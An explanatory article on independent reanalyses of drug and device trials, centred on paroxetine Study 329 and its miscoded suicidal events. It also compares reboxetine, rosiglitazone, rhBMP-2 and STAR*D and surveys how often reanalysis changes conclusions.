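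### The trial and the 2001 article

Between April 1994 and March 1997, twelve psychiatric centres in the United States and Canada enrolled 275 adolescents aged 12 to 18 who had been depressed for at least eight weeks. The sponsor randomly assigned 93 of them to paroxetine, 95 to imipramine (an older antidepressant) and 87 to placebo. Investigators saw the patients weekly for eight weeks, and those who improved could continue treatment for another six months. The trial excluded anyone with a definite suicide plan, a suicide attempt during the current episode or a past attempt by overdose.

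The protocol named two main outcomes, both based on the Hamilton depression scale (HAM-D), on which a clinician scores symptoms from 0 to 52. One was the average fall in score over eight weeks. The other was the share of patients who responded, meaning their score fell by at least half or ended at 8 or below. Under the protocol, a 4-point difference between drug and placebo counted as large enough to matter to patients.

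Martin Keller, a psychiatrist at Brown University, and 21 co-authors published the results in the *Journal of the American Academy of Child and Adolescent Psychiatry*. They concluded that paroxetine was "generally well tolerated and effective" for adolescents with major depression. According to *Of Sophists and Spin-Doctors*, a writer at a medical communications company produced every draft from a summary of the sponsor's report, with limited input from the named authors. The authors have denied that the article was ghostwritten. The sponsor sent copies to doctors who were prescribing paroxetine to adolescents, a use the FDA had never approved.

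An FDA officer who reviewed the trial in 2002 called it "a failed trial" because neither drug had done significantly better than placebo. That year, American doctors wrote more than two million paroxetine prescriptions for children and adolescents, according to figures from New York's attorney general. *No correction, no retraction, no apology, no comment* (Doshi, 2015) reports that the company had marketed Study 329 as showing "REMARKABLE Efficacy and Safety".

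### The RIAT procedure

In June 2013, *Restoring invisible and abandoned trials*, by Doshi, Dickersin and colleagues, proposed a way for outsiders to publish trials that sponsors had left unpublished or misreported. The group called it RIAT, after the paper's title. They had about 178,000 pages of company documents, mostly from lawsuits and requests to EMA, and listed Study 329 among the published trials that needed correcting.

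A team that wants to restore a trial first collects its clinical study report and evidence that the sponsor has abandoned it. For a published trial, this means evidence that the article is misleading and that its authors have not corrected it. The team then publicly announces which records it holds and notifies the sponsor and the original authors, who have 365 days to publish the trial or correct the article. In the first round, Doshi and colleagues also asked companies to reply within 30 days if they intended to do so. If no publication or correction appears, the team can write the article and submit it to a journal.

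Researchers who reanalyse a trial under the Restoring Invisible and Abandoned Trials (RIAT) initiative must report the analyses that the protocol specified and label any others as exploratory. They must also release the underlying data and complete an audit record showing which pages of the study report they used. The protocol rule is the most important safeguard because it applies to critics as well as sponsors.

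The RIAT researchers wrote to GSK on 14 June 2013. GSK did not offer to correct any of its trials, and later replied that the Keller article "accurately reflects the honestly-held views of the clinical investigator authors" and was not false or misleading. A team of seven then set out to reanalyse Study 329. It included the psychiatrist David Healy, who had co-written the RIAT proposal, and Jon Jureidini, a child psychiatrist who had criticised the article for a decade. The team sent GSK its analysis plan in October 2013, and the company approved it in December.

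### Working through the "periscope"

The main report of the trial and most of its appendices were already on GSK's website. According to *The Troubled Life of Study 329* (Healy, 2015), GSK had settled a fraud lawsuit by New York State over paroxetine for $2.5 million in 2004 and promised to make its trial data accessible. The reanalysis team still needed the electronic dataset, which GSK provided through a remote system. *Restoring Study 329* (Le Noury, Nardo and colleagues, 2015) describes the reanalysis that followed.

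When the reanalysis team compared the report's listings of adverse events with its narratives about individual patients, they found events in the narratives that nobody had copied into the listings. Some of the investigators' entries also had no code. The team therefore asked for the completed case report forms. After long correspondence, GSK put all 275 patients' forms, about 77,000 pages, on the same system.

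The team called the system "the periscope". It showed the forms one page at a time on a single screen, although the statistical work required several spreadsheets open at once. They could not print pages, write notes on them or sort the reports of harm. They also could not prepare identical packets for several people to code independently, which would have been the best protection against bias. In practice, only one person could read the forms, and a second checked unclear cases.

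The team spent about a thousand hours reviewing the forms of 93 patients, roughly a third of the total. They chose the 85 patients listed as withdrawn in the company's report, plus eight others who, according to the report, had become suicidal. At least 1,000 pages of these forms were missing. One form contained an inserted sheet marking pages 114 to 223 as missing, with no reason given.

Reading these patients' forms first was sensible because they were the most likely to have had serious problems. But for the same reason, nobody can use their forms to estimate how many events the company missed among the other 182 patients.

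### How added outcomes made the drug look effective

The reanalysis gave these results for the two main outcomes. For patients who dropped out, it used their last available score, as the protocol required.

| Result at eight weeks | Paroxetine | Imipramine | Placebo | P value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average fall in HAM-D score (95% interval) | 10.7 (9.1 to 12.3) | 9.0 (7.4 to 10.5) | 9.1 (7.5 to 10.7) | 0.20 |
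| Patients who responded | 66.7% | 58.5% | 55.2% | 0.27 |

The P values test whether the three groups differ at all, and differences this large could easily arise by chance. No secondary outcome in the protocol showed a significant difference either.

Depression scores fell 1.6 points more on paroxetine than on placebo. The published standard errors imply a 95% interval from about 0.7 points worse than placebo to 3.9 points better, so the trial just about rules out the 4-point benefit it was designed to detect, but not a smaller one. Le Noury and colleagues call the drug "ineffective", which is slightly stronger than their figures support. *Antidepressants in Children and Adolescents*, a 2020 review of earlier reviews, cites a similarly uncertain pooled estimate for paroxetine in young people of 0.16 standard deviations better than placebo, with an interval from 0.86 better to 0.54 worse.

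The team's efficacy results matched those in the company's own report, so the team did not need the dataset or the forms to show that the trial had failed. Attentive readers could already see this from the article, and in a 2003 letter to the journal, Jureidini and a colleague, Tonkin, pointed out that paroxetine had not differed significantly from placebo on either main outcome. The letter appears in *the lesson of Study 329* on 1boringoldman, the blog of John Nardo, another member of the reanalysis team.

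Keller and his co-authors based their positive conclusion on four outcomes that were not in the protocol, the only ones in the article with statistically significant results. The protocol had two main and six secondary outcomes. *Study 329* (Jureidini, Healy and colleagues, 2016) counts 19 more that the company added, some after it knew which patients had received which treatment.

If a drug does nothing and researchers test it on 19 unrelated outcomes, there is a 62% chance that at least one will look significant. Most of the outcomes in Study 329 measured the same depression in slightly different ways, which makes several more likely to reach significance together by chance. The four significant results are therefore much weaker evidence than they appear. Those four measures also reached significance only in the final week, not at any of the seven earlier weekly assessments.

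The article also departed from the protocol in its statistical tests. Because the trial had three groups, the protocol required the company to test first for any difference among them, and to compare each drug with placebo only if it found one. The company's report and the article gave only the separate comparisons with placebo. Statisticians disagree about whether the first test is necessary, as Le Noury and colleagues acknowledge. Omitting it does not change the conclusion for the main outcomes, because paroxetine was not significantly better than placebo in a direct comparison either.

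According to the company's report, the four added outcomes came from an analysis plan written about two months before anyone learned which patients had received which treatment. If so, the company could not have chosen them because of the results. But the report does not include the plan, and GSK never produced it despite repeated requests. The company also did not file the added outcomes as a formal amendment to the protocol, as it had done with other changes.

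Keller and several co-authors also argued that the HAM-D was a poor measure of depression in young people. This concern was reasonable, because psychiatrists in the 1990s were unsure which scale to use, but it doesn't explain the changes. Two of the four added outcomes came from the HAM-D, and none of the dropped secondary outcomes did.

Zarin and Tse used Study 329 to work out which kinds of disclosure would have revealed which problems. Public registration would have shown readers much earlier that the trial's outcomes had changed, and that the company had run other trials of paroxetine in depressed children. Healy names two, Studies 377 and 701, that were also negative and almost unknown outside the company. In an internal document that became public in February 2004, the company acknowledged that neither Study 329 nor Study 377 had shown that the drug worked in minors. According to Healy,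 the document contained a proposal to publish the favourable parts of Study 329 for commercial reasons.

### Suicidal events from form to table

Investigators asked patients an open question, such as whether they had felt different in any way since the last visit. The company's coders classified the answers using an in-house dictionary, ADECS. They coded most descriptions of suicidal thoughts or acts as "emotional lability", which doctors would normally take to mean rapid mood changes. Le Noury and colleagues recoded the same entries with MedDRA, the standard dictionary, which has separate terms for suicidal thoughts and for self-harm or attempted suicide.

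The count also depended on where the company drew the line between phases of the trial. One patient attempted suicide three days after stopping paroxetine. The company recorded this patient as having withdrawn during the six-month continuation phase because of an "adverse event including intercurrent illness", so the suicide attempt did not appear in the eight-week results. The reanalysis team moved the case into the 30-day follow-up after the first phase and recorded the reason for withdrawal as a suicide attempt.

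The article obscured psychiatric harms further. Its tables gave only events that occurred in at least 5% of patients, so agitation could be missing from them if coders split it among terms such as anxiety, nervousness and "emotional lability". The article also put psychiatric events in the same "nervous system" group as headaches and dizziness, which were common on every treatment. Patients on paroxetine had less than twice as many events in that group as patients on placebo (115 against 65), but about four times as many without the headaches and dizziness (61 against 15).

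The table shows how many patients each source reported as suicidal or harming themselves.

| Source | Paroxetine (93 patients) | Imipramine (95) | Placebo (87) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 article | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Company's report, first eight weeks | 7 | 3 | 1 |
| Reanalysis, including the period when patients came off the drug | 11 | 4 | 2 |

The team regarded one of the imipramine cases and one of the placebo cases as only possible. The article and the company's report mostly listed their cases as "emotional lability", so even the five in the article were hard to recognise.

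The number on paroxetine rose from 7 to 11 partly because of better coding and partly because the team also counted events during the taper, when patients gradually stopped treatment. Including these events is reasonable, because coming off paroxetine can itself cause psychiatric symptoms, but it makes the last row of the table not quite comparable with the row above it.

Le Noury and colleagues did not run statistical tests on harms because they knew of no valid way to interpret the results. As a rough guide, a standard exact test shows that if paroxetine had no effect on suicidal behaviour, a gap at least as large as the article's 5 against 1 would occur by chance about one time in five, and a gap at least as large as 11 against 2 about one time in fifty.

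Other figures that depend less on the recoding also show more harm among patients on paroxetine. Investigators rated 32 psychiatric events on paroxetine as severe, compared with 4 on imipramine and 6 on placebo. The 2001 article reported serious adverse events in 11 patients on paroxetine and 2 on placebo, but played this down by adding that investigators thought only one of the 11 cases was related to the drug. Such judgements were not very reliable. One investigator, who knew a patient was taking placebo, still called the patient's suicidal episode "definitely related to treatment", on the grounds that the treatment had not worked.

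### What the original forms added

Zarin and Tse concluded that outsiders needed the original forms to detect the miscoded suicidal events. But the reanalysis cites the company's report, not the forms, as the source of its 11 cases. The report's appendices, which were already public, printed the investigators' wording beside each code. Anyone who read them could have found most of the problem without access to the forms.

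The forms contained adverse events that the company had never transferred to its listings. For the patients whose forms the team read, there were 159 events on paroxetine in the forms and 136 in the listings. On placebo, there were 77 in the forms and 67 in the listings. The company had therefore missed a similar share in both groups, 14% and 13%, which would have made little difference to a comparison of total harms. The omissions may have mattered more for psychiatric harms, which made up 12 of the 23 missing events on paroxetine and 4 of the 10 on placebo.

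The team also used the forms and narratives to revise the recorded reasons for leaving the trial. The company's listing of withdrawals during the first phase attributed only one to suicidal thoughts or behaviour, that of a patient on paroxetine who had taken an overdose. The team attributed eight more to suicidality: five on paroxetine, two on imipramine and one on placebo. They also found other errors that favoured paroxetine. Investigators at four centres had recorded six placebo patients as stopping at eight weeks because the treatment had not worked, although their scores had improved enough to count as a response.

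### Objections to the reanalysis

Members of the team had reasons to want a damaging result. Healy had testified for plaintiffs in lawsuits over paroxetine. The law firm Baum Hedlund had paid Jureidini to analyse GSK documents for a class action over Study 329. Some of the team were also discussing a book about the case. The BMJ, which published the reanalysis, was connected to the project through its associate editor Peter Doshi, who had led the RIAT proposal. The journal still seems to have been demanding, as Healy wrote that the team needed about a year to produce a version it would accept.

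The efficacy results agree with the company's own figures and with the FDA's conclusion in 2002, so these interests are no reason to doubt them. The interests matter more for the harms results, where the team had to make judgements. The protocol did not name a coding dictionary, so the rule that RIAT authors must follow the protocol gave much less protection against bias here.

Nine of the original authors responded to the reanalysis shortly before it appeared, in a letter that Healy reproduced. Ten of the original authors later signed a reply in the BMJ. According to Jureidini and colleagues, they accused the reanalysis team of bias and of coding harms without blinding. The charge about blinding conflicts with the published method, in which a research assistant who took no part in the coding copied the investigators' terms into spreadsheets and left out the drug names until the coding was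 complete. Either Joanna Le Noury or Healy coded the terms, and the other checked them.

Blinding keeps coders from treating one group differently, but they can still apply too broad a definition of suicidality to everyone. Both coders belonged to the same team, and two people from opposing sides might have disagreed more often. Le Noury and colleagues named three cases that others might reasonably classify differently. If all three were on paroxetine and another coder rejected them, the count would be 8 against 2, a gap that chance would produce about one time in ten. The difference would still suggest harm, but this trial alone would be weak evidence of it.

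Coding choices can greatly change event totals. MedDRA allows dizziness to be coded as either neurological or cardiovascular, and the team coded all of it as cardiovascular. This helped raise the number of cardiovascular events on imipramine from 60 in the company's report to 130. The team's conclusion that imipramine caused cardiovascular problems does not depend on this choice, because the company had itself counted 60 cardiovascular events on imipramine and only 12 on placebo.

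The original authors also cited a reanalysis by Bridge and colleagues that found no significant difference in suicidality between paroxetine and placebo. Jureidini and colleagues replied that Bridge had taken the numbers from the 2001 article. If so, the Bridge reanalysis is not an independent check on that article.

Evidence from other trials is more useful. Discover's *Paxil* describes a pooled analysis in which suicidal thoughts or behaviour were more common on paroxetine than on placebo among patients aged 25 or younger. In 2003 the British regulator advised doctors not to prescribe paroxetine and most similar drugs to depressed patients under 18, and in 2004 the FDA required its strongest warning on the whole class. Regulators therefore already recognised the danger when the 2015 reanalysis showed in detail how a trial that contained signs of it had become an article calling the drug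 well tolerated.

### The settlement and the journal's response

In 2012, three years before the reanalysis appeared, GSK agreed to pay $3 billion to settle American civil and criminal charges involving three drugs. The charges included unlawful promotion of paroxetine for adolescents. Prosecutors also alleged that GSK had helped to prepare and distribute "a misleading medical journal article", the paper by Keller and colleagues.

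The journal did not retract or correct the article after the settlement or the reanalysis. An earlier editor, Mina Dulcan, had already declined to retract it. The journal first responded publicly on 30 September 2025 by attaching an expression of concern, a notice that warns readers of doubts about a paper under investigation. Retraction Watch's *Controversial Paxil “Study 329” earns expression of concern after critic sues publisher* quotes the notice, which says only that people have raised concerns and that a review is under way, and does not mention suicidal events or added outcomes. Doshi complained that it was "devoid of detail" and asked who was conducting the review, what it covered and whether the journal would publish the findings.

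Three weeks earlier, on 8 September, the lawyer George Murgatroyd had sued the journal's owner, the American Academy of Child and Adolescent Psychiatry, and its publisher, Elsevier. Murgatroyd had represented families whose children died by suicide after taking Paxil. According to Healy, during the earlier paroxetine lawsuits Murgatroyd was at Baum Hedlund, the firm that had paid Jureidini. The journal's website sold access to the article for $41.50, and Murgatroyd argued that this broke a consumer protection law in Washington, DC. He asked the court to order a retraction.

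A STAT news story from 25 August, two weeks before the lawsuit, reported that the journal was already examining the paper (opening reposted by Awesome Capital, 2025). The lawsuit therefore did not start the review, but Murgatroyd and Jureidini both believe it led to the expression of concern, and the timing fits.

Judge Robert Okun dismissed the case on 24 March 2026. According to Retraction Watch's *Judge tosses lawsuit over controversial Paxil ‘Study 329’*, the law applies to things people normally buy or receive for personal or household use. The judge found that Murgatroyd had not plausibly shown that a journal article was one of them, and so had no standing to sue. He did not rule on whether the article was misleading. Murgatroyd can file again with a different argument. He has also complained to the US National Library of Medicine and to the companies behind Scopus and Web of Science,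 whose databases help researchers find the article. The journal has not announced the outcome of its review.

### The article's continuing use

By autumn 2025, other papers had cited the Keller article 451 times. Many of those citations are probably critical, but Jureidini told Retraction Watch that some researchers still cite it favourably.

Systematic reviewers also continue to use the trial, with good reason. It was randomised, and leaving it out would discard evidence that paroxetine did little. *Effect of antidepressants on functioning and quality of life outcomes*, a 2022 meta-analysis, appears to include it. That review has three paroxetine trials, and one of its trials measured functioning with the checklist used in Study 329.

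Reviewers can copy the article's main depression scores without repeating its false conclusion, because those figures were accurate. But if they copy its count of suicidal patients, they will record 5 on paroxetine, when the company's own report had 7 and the reanalysis found 11.

Some reviewers now take the reanalysis into account. In *Comparative efficacy of antidepressants for acute adolescent major depressive disorder*, Gong, Zeng and colleagues (2026) rated Study 329 at high risk of bias because of the reanalysis and other evidence of selective reporting. They used its results only in supplementary analyses, apparently because their main analysis accepted only unadjusted averages for each group and the trial reported its depression scores in a different form. They learned of the problems from the reanalysis, since the expression of concern does not describe them.

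## What other reanalyses overturned, and how often

Study 329 is a single trial that critics had suspected for a decade before they reanalysed it. Other reanalyses have had more varied results. Adding unpublished trials overturned the published case for the antidepressant reboxetine, while a re-examination of a large trial of the diabetes drug rosiglitazone supported the original result. When researchers picked trials they did not particularly suspect, the main conclusions nearly always held up, but they could get data for fewer than half of the trials.

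### Two reviews of Medtronic's bone-growth protein

Surgeons treat some back problems by fusing vertebrae, traditionally with a graft of bone from the patient's hip. Medtronic's protein rhBMP-2, sold as Infuse, makes bone grow without a graft. Articles on the company's trials reported that it fused bone at least as well as a graft and caused no more adverse events. Doubts grew after 2008, when the FDA warned of life-threatening complications in neck surgery, a use it had not approved. According to *A Narrative Review on Recombinant Human Bone Morphogenetic Protein 2*, US Senate staff later found that Medtronic had helped draft, edit and shape journal articles by its physician consultants.

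In August 2011 Medtronic agreed to release its data through YODA, which then commissioned two reviews of the same question, one from a team at the University of York in Britain and the other from a team at Oregon Health & Science University. Both teams received patient-level data from 17 trials with 2,091 participants, along with protocols and internal reports, and neither knew what the other was doing. The reviews appeared on the same day in June 2013. *Comparison of two independent systematic reviews of trials* (Low, Ross and colleagues, 2017) compares the two reviews' results.

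| Relative risk, rhBMP-2 against control (95% interval) | York | Oregon |
|---|---|---|
| Successful fusion at 24 months | 1.14 (1.03 to 1.25), all operations | 1.05 (0.88 to 1.24), operations from the front; 1.16 (0.96 to 1.41), operations from the back |
| Cancer by 24 months | Not reported | 3.45 (1.98 to 6.00) |
| Cancer by 48 months | 1.98 (0.86 to 4.54) | 1.82 (0.84 to 3.95) |

The York team concluded that the protein improved fusion but reduced pain by too little to matter to patients. The Oregon team concluded that it had no proven advantage over a graft. Oregon's estimate of the effect on fusion for operations from the back was slightly higher than York's overall figure, but Oregon had split the patients by type of operation, which left too few in each group for a modest difference to reach statistical significance. York had checked whether the effect varied by type of operation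 and found no evidence that it did, which is a fair reason for keeping the patients together.

The two teams' cancer results at 48 months were almost the same. Oregon based its warning about cancer more on the 24-month result, which York did not calculate. Oregon also urged caution because the cancers were of different kinds.

Both reviews largely upheld the claim that the protein fuses bone, but they cast more doubt on the published account of its safety and on the idea that patients gained much from it. Reanalysis could not correct some of the trials' weaknesses. The Oregon review, *Effectiveness and harms of recombinant human bone morphogenetic protein-2 in spine fusion* (2013), noted that the trials had recorded harms poorly and that the people assessing outcomes knew which treatment each patient had received.

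### Reboxetine and the missing trials

The German institute IQWiG first had to find out how many trials of reboxetine existed, whereas the reviewers of rhBMP-2 had Medtronic's full set of trials from the start. Doctors in many European countries could prescribe reboxetine from 1997. According to Dimond in Genetic Engineering & Biotechnology News, the FDA gave the drug preliminary approval in 1999 but refused final approval in 2001 after further trials in the United States and Canada, citing "a lack of compelling evidence of efficacy".

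Before IQWiG uses a company's unpublished data, it asks the company to sign an agreement to list every trial it sponsored, supply full documents for the ones IQWiG selects, and let the institute publish the results. Otherwise a company could send only its favourable trials. Pfizer, which made reboxetine, did not at first provide a complete list. IQWiG therefore said in a preliminary report that it could not assess the drug. At least 16 trials with about 4,600 patients existed, and IQWiG could not see data on almost two-thirds of those patients. Pfizer then handed over most of what was missing.

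*Reboxetine for acute treatment of major depression* (Eyding, Lelgemann and colleagues, 2010) analysed 13 trials with 4,098 patients. Data on 74% of the patients had never been published. Across the seven trials in the main comparison with placebo, 42.8% of patients on reboxetine and 39.0% on placebo reached remission (odds ratio 1.17, 0.91 to 1.51). Patients on reboxetine had about 20% lower odds of remission than those on selective serotonin reuptake inhibitors (SSRIs), the class that includes paroxetine. Compared with patients on placebo, they had more than twice the odds of stopping treatment because of an adverse event.

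Published data overestimated reboxetine's benefit over placebo by up to 115%. In the one fully published trial in the main comparison, which had 254 patients, the odds of remission were 2.51 times as high on reboxetine as on placebo. Across all seven trials, they were only 1.17 times as high, and 2.51 is 115% more than 1.17. The article on the published trial may have been entirely accurate, but readers overestimated the benefit because they could not see the other six trials.

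Trials of antidepressants sometimes fail to detect a benefit even from a drug that works, because many patients on placebo improve. Eyding and colleagues checked for this in four trials that compared reboxetine with both placebo and an SSRI. Reboxetine did no better than placebo in these trials, but the SSRIs did, so the trials could detect a benefit.

The team called reboxetine "ineffective", which slightly overstates the results. A small advantage over placebo remains possible, and in one small trial of hospital patients, 20 of 27 responded to the drug compared with 5 of 25 on placebo. The evidence that it works less well than SSRIs is stronger, and that comparison matters more to a doctor choosing between them. The team's analysis contradicted a British national guideline, which had relied on published studies and described reboxetine as better than placebo and as effective as other antidepressants.

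Eyding and colleagues had no patient-level data. A complete list of trials and the clinical study reports were enough to overturn the published picture.

### Rosiglitazone and the heart

Rosiglitazone, which GSK sold as Avandia, lowers blood sugar in people with type 2 diabetes. A 2007 meta-analysis pooled the results of 42 trials and found 43% higher odds of a heart attack on the drug (odds ratio 1.43, confidence interval 1.03 to 1.98). *Cardiovascular safety of non-insulin pharmacotherapy for type 2 diabetes* notes that many of the trials were unpublished. The analysts took their results from summaries in a trial registry. The finding was alarming but fragile, because the lower end of the interval was close to 1 and the trials had not been designed to study the heart.

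GSK was running a trial, RECORD, to answer the question. It randomly assigned 4,447 patients to rosiglitazone with one of two older diabetes drugs, or to the two older drugs together. After an average of 5.5 years, patients in the two groups were about equally likely to be hospitalized for or die from heart or blood-vessel disease (hazard ratio 0.99, 0.85 to 1.16). But patients and doctors knew who was taking rosiglitazone. FDA advisers worried that investigators had missed or mishandled events, and the agency required GSK to pay for an independent check.

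*Results of a reevaluation of cardiovascular outcomes in the RECORD trial* (Mahaffey, Hafley and colleagues, 2013) describes how a team at Duke University carried out the reevaluation. A computer program searched the trial's data for signs of a death, heart attack or stroke, and staff read the case report forms to find other possible events. They removed any mention of the assigned drug and sent 2,210 possible events to physicians. Two physicians judged each event independently, and a committee settled disagreements.

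| Outcome | Original count, rosiglitazone v control | Original hazard ratio | Duke count | Duke hazard ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cardiovascular death, heart attack or stroke | 154 v 165 | 0.93 (0.74 to 1.15) | 181 v 188 | 0.95 (0.78 to 1.17) |
| Heart attack | 64 v 56 | 1.14 (0.80 to 1.63) | 68 v 60 | 1.13 (0.80 to 1.59) |
| Death from any cause | 136 v 157 | 0.86 (0.68 to 1.08) | 139 v 160 | 0.86 (0.68 to 1.08) |

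The Duke team found additional events in both groups, but the comparison between them barely changed. This is good evidence that GSK's original reviewers had not biased the count. It is weaker evidence that the drug is safe for the heart, because the interval for heart attacks still includes the 43% increase that caused the alarm. The physicians thought they had enough information to classify only 45.5% of the deaths. When the team asked hospitals for more detail on 70 suspected heart attacks and strokes, only 19 requests produced anything new, according to an abstract posted by Stanford Health Care.

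Husten (2013), in *Report on the RECORD Trial Released*, predicted that the result would not satisfy rosiglitazone's critics. The FDA nevertheless lifted its restrictions on the drug that year. European regulators had suspended it in 2010.

For *Updating insights into rosiglitazone and cardiovascular risk through shared data* (2020), Wallach, Wang and colleagues obtained patient-level data from GSK's other trials through CSDR, one of the platforms for data requests. They could compare 29 of the trials with the summaries used in earlier meta-analyses. The patient-level data included more heart attacks than the summaries in 26 of the 29 trials, and fewer cardiovascular deaths in five.

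The summaries were poor records of individual events and missed some heart attacks, but Wallach and colleagues got broadly similar estimates when they analysed the same trials using summaries and then patient-level data. In the 33 trials with patient-level data, the odds ratio for a heart attack was 1.17 (0.92 to 1.51), and it fell to 1.09 (0.88 to 1.35) when they added trials for which they had only summaries. The clearest harm was heart failure (1.54, 1.14 to 2.09), about which regulators had already issued warnings. The team counted coded adverse events that physicians had not reviewed, as they had in RECORD, so some of the additional heart attacks may be doubtful diagnoses.

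The analysis also shows that results can depend heavily on method even when everyone has the data. Wallach and colleagues compared patients within each trial, then combined the results, and reported 33% higher odds on rosiglitazone for a combined outcome of heart attack, heart failure or death. This was the right approach because patients are comparable only within their own trial. Adding up the patients across trials gives nearly equal rates: 274 events among 11,837 people on the drug (2.31%) and 219 among 9,319 in the control groups (2.35%). That total is misleading because the trials differed in length and risk, and many had groups of unequal size.

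### STAR\*D and the 67% remission rate

The sponsors in the cases so far had a product to sell, but the US National Institute of Mental Health (NIMH) sponsored STAR\*D, the largest prospective trial of antidepressants, at a cost of $35 million. The trial enrolled 4,041 adults with depression, gave them all the SSRI citalopram, and offered those who did not recover up to three further treatments. It had no placebo group. In 2006 the investigators published a summary article whose abstract gave an overall remission rate of 67% after up to four treatments. NIMH's director and the *New York Times* later repeated the figure as roughly or nearly 70%.

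Pigott, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *What are the treatment remission, response and extent of improvement rates*, reanalysed the trial under the RIAT procedure. In March 2019 they notified the original investigators, who replied that the data were in the public domain and that they had no interest in reanalysing them. NIMH gave the team access in July, a much quicker process than getting the forms for Study 329. Pigott had already published criticisms of the trial and was hardly neutral.

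The reanalysis put the remission rate at 35.0%. The two teams differed on three choices.

The first was the measure of depression. The protocol specified the Hamilton scale, which interviewers who did not know the patient's treatment status scored by telephone. The summary article used a questionnaire that patients filled in at the clinic, although the protocol had ruled out clinic assessments as research outcomes. Pigott and colleagues used the Hamilton scale and counted patients with no final Hamilton score as not recovered. When they used questionnaire scores in place of missing Hamilton scores, the recovery rate rose to 41.3%.

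The teams also counted different patients. Pigott and colleagues left out 931 people without a high enough Hamilton score at the start, including 99 whose scores already met the definition of remission. They restored 370 who had started citalopram and dropped out early.

The third difference was how the two analyses handled patients who left the trial. The summary article's 67% was a theoretical rate, calculated as if the patients who left had stayed and recovered as often as the others. In the reanalysis, about a third of patients left after the first treatment, another third of the remainder after the second, and nearly half after the third.

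Pigott and colleagues found remission rates of 25.5%, 21.3%, 13.2% and 10.4% at the four steps. If everyone who had not recovered had gone on to the next step and recovered at those rates, the total would have been 54%. By this rough calculation, the dropout assumption accounts for 19 of the 32 percentage points between the two results, and the choice of scale and patients accounts for the other 13. Using the questionnaire to fill in missing scores raises the total to 61%, and the assumption then explains more of the gap.

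The original investigators defended their figure in *The STAR\*D Data Remain Strong* (Rush, Trivedi and colleagues, 2023). They said the reanalysts had removed 941 patients under rules made up afterwards, and that this probably explained most of the difference. The calculation above suggests that the removals do not explain most of it. The rule that removed most of those patients also came from the investigators' own article on the first treatment, although the reanalysts chose to apply it to the later steps.

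Rush and colleagues also argued that a rate of 35% was implausible because it would mean that the second, third and fourth treatments together had added only about 7 points to the first. In the reanalysis, those treatments added 9.5 points. The gain was small mainly because only 1,134 of the 3,110 patients went on to a second treatment, so it is consistent with reasonable success rates among those who did.

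The investigators' defence of the questionnaire is better. The Hamilton interview took place only at the start and end of each step, so patients who left early often had no final score. Patients completed the questionnaire at every visit, so it could show improvement in those who left early, and some of them had probably improved. The share of patients known to have recovered is therefore probably closer to 41% than to 35%. The investigators also pointed out that the summary article stated its assumptions and was not one of the trial's planned analyses. But the abstract gave the 67% figure without those assumptions, and most people who repeated it also left them out.

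The reanalysts asked for the retraction of five articles on the trial, according to *Investigators Who Blew the Whistle On STAR\*D Fraud Call for Retraction*, published by Mad in America, a website critical of mainstream psychiatry. The reanalysis does not establish fraud. It has also done little to displace the claim that nearly 70% of patients became free of symptoms by the fourth antidepressant. Horgan (2025), in *The “Scandal” Behind the Biggest Study of Antidepressants Ever*, found that the *New York Times* was still repeating it in February 2025.

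### What journal articles leave out

Beate Wieseler and colleagues at IQWiG compared clinical study reports with journal articles and registry entries for the 101 trials for which companies had given the institute a full report. They assessed 1,080 outcomes concerning how patients feel, function or survive. According to EQUATOR Network's *Publicly available sources provide insufficient information on patient-relevant outcomes of clinical trials* (2013), the study reports gave complete information on 86% of these outcomes, versus 39% for articles and registry entries combined.

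The trials are not a random sample, and those whose reports companies kept back may well have had larger gaps.

Registries fill part of the gap, especially for harms. Relias Media's *Study: Not all published trial data is complete* describes a comparison in which 99% of registry entries and 63% of the matching articles fully reported serious adverse events. For adverse events in general, the figures were 73% and 45%.

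*Assessment of Adverse Events in Protocols, Clinical Study Reports, and Published Papers of Trials of Orlistat* (Schroll, Penninga and Gøtzsche, 2016) compared the published articles on seven trials with the clinical study reports that EMA released after the Ombudsman's ruling. The articles included between 3% and 33% of the adverse events that investigators had recorded. For one trial, the team counted by hand 1,318 further events that were listed in an appendix but missing from the main report's totals.

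These percentages show how often an article could mislead, but finding out how often articles do mislead requires redoing the analyses. A dozen-page article isn't expected to list every cold and headache, and leaving out two-thirds of the events doesn't distort the comparison if the same share is missing from each group. That was roughly true of the heart attacks missing from the rosiglitazone summaries. It was not true of the orlistat trial with the hand count, where patients on the drug had spent more days with adverse events than those on placebo, a difference that neither the report nor the article mentioned.

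### How often the data arrive and the conclusions change

Three surveys have tried to answer that question, and their results look contradictory.

| Survey | Trials | Data obtained | Result of reanalysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ebrahim and colleagues, 2014 | 37 reanalyses that someone had already published | Not applicable | 13 reached a different interpretation (35%) |
| Naudet and colleagues, 2018 | 37 trials in two journals that required data sharing | 17 (46%) | 14 fully reproduced, 2 with errors but similar conclusions, 1 impossible to check |
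| Siebert and colleagues, 2022 | 62 random trials behind new EU medicines | 10 (16%) | Main conclusions reproduced in all 10 |

For *Reanalyses of Randomized Clinical Trial Data*, Ebrahim, Sohani and colleagues searched the medical literature for published reanalyses. Reanalyses that confirm a result are less likely to be published, so this method overestimates how often reanalysis changes a conclusion. Only five of the 37 reanalyses had no author in common with the original trial, which may be why the changed conclusions mostly favoured the treatment. Of the 13 changed conclusions, nine implied that doctors should treat more patients, one that they should treat fewer, and three that they should treat different ones.

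Naudet, Sakarovitch and colleagues started instead from trials published in the *BMJ* and *PLOS Medicine* under policies that required authors to share data, and asked for the data (*Data sharing and reanalysis of randomized controlled trials in leading biomedical journals with a full data sharing policy*). Siebert and colleagues did the same with their random sample of trials behind EU approvals. In that project, one researcher assembled the data and protocol for each trial, and a second redid the analysis without seeing the original report.

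The two later surveys completed reanalyses of 26 trials in total, and none reversed a trial's main conclusion. With so few trials, that result is still consistent with a true reversal rate as high as about 13%. The same research group led both surveys, so a similar survey by another group would be valuable.

The trials whose data never arrived are a bigger problem. Siebert and colleagues counted all 52 of theirs as not reproducible, which fairly describes what an outsider can check but doesn't show whether the results were wrong. The true rate of misleading results would be 84% if all 52 were misleading and zero if none were. A sponsor with something to hide has more reason to refuse, but refusals also reflect slow lawyers, patients' consent forms and companies' blanket policies on recent drugs, and nobody knows how much each reason contributes.

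Reproducing a trial's main result is also a narrow test. In both surveys, researchers reanalyzed the main outcomes using datasets that the sponsor or investigators had prepared. The one fully published placebo-controlled trial of reboxetine could have passed this test, because the problem was that other trials were unpublished. The test would also have missed a miscoded suicide attempt. The surveys give good reason to think that sponsors rarely miscalculate their main results, but they provide little information about the other ways an article can mislead.

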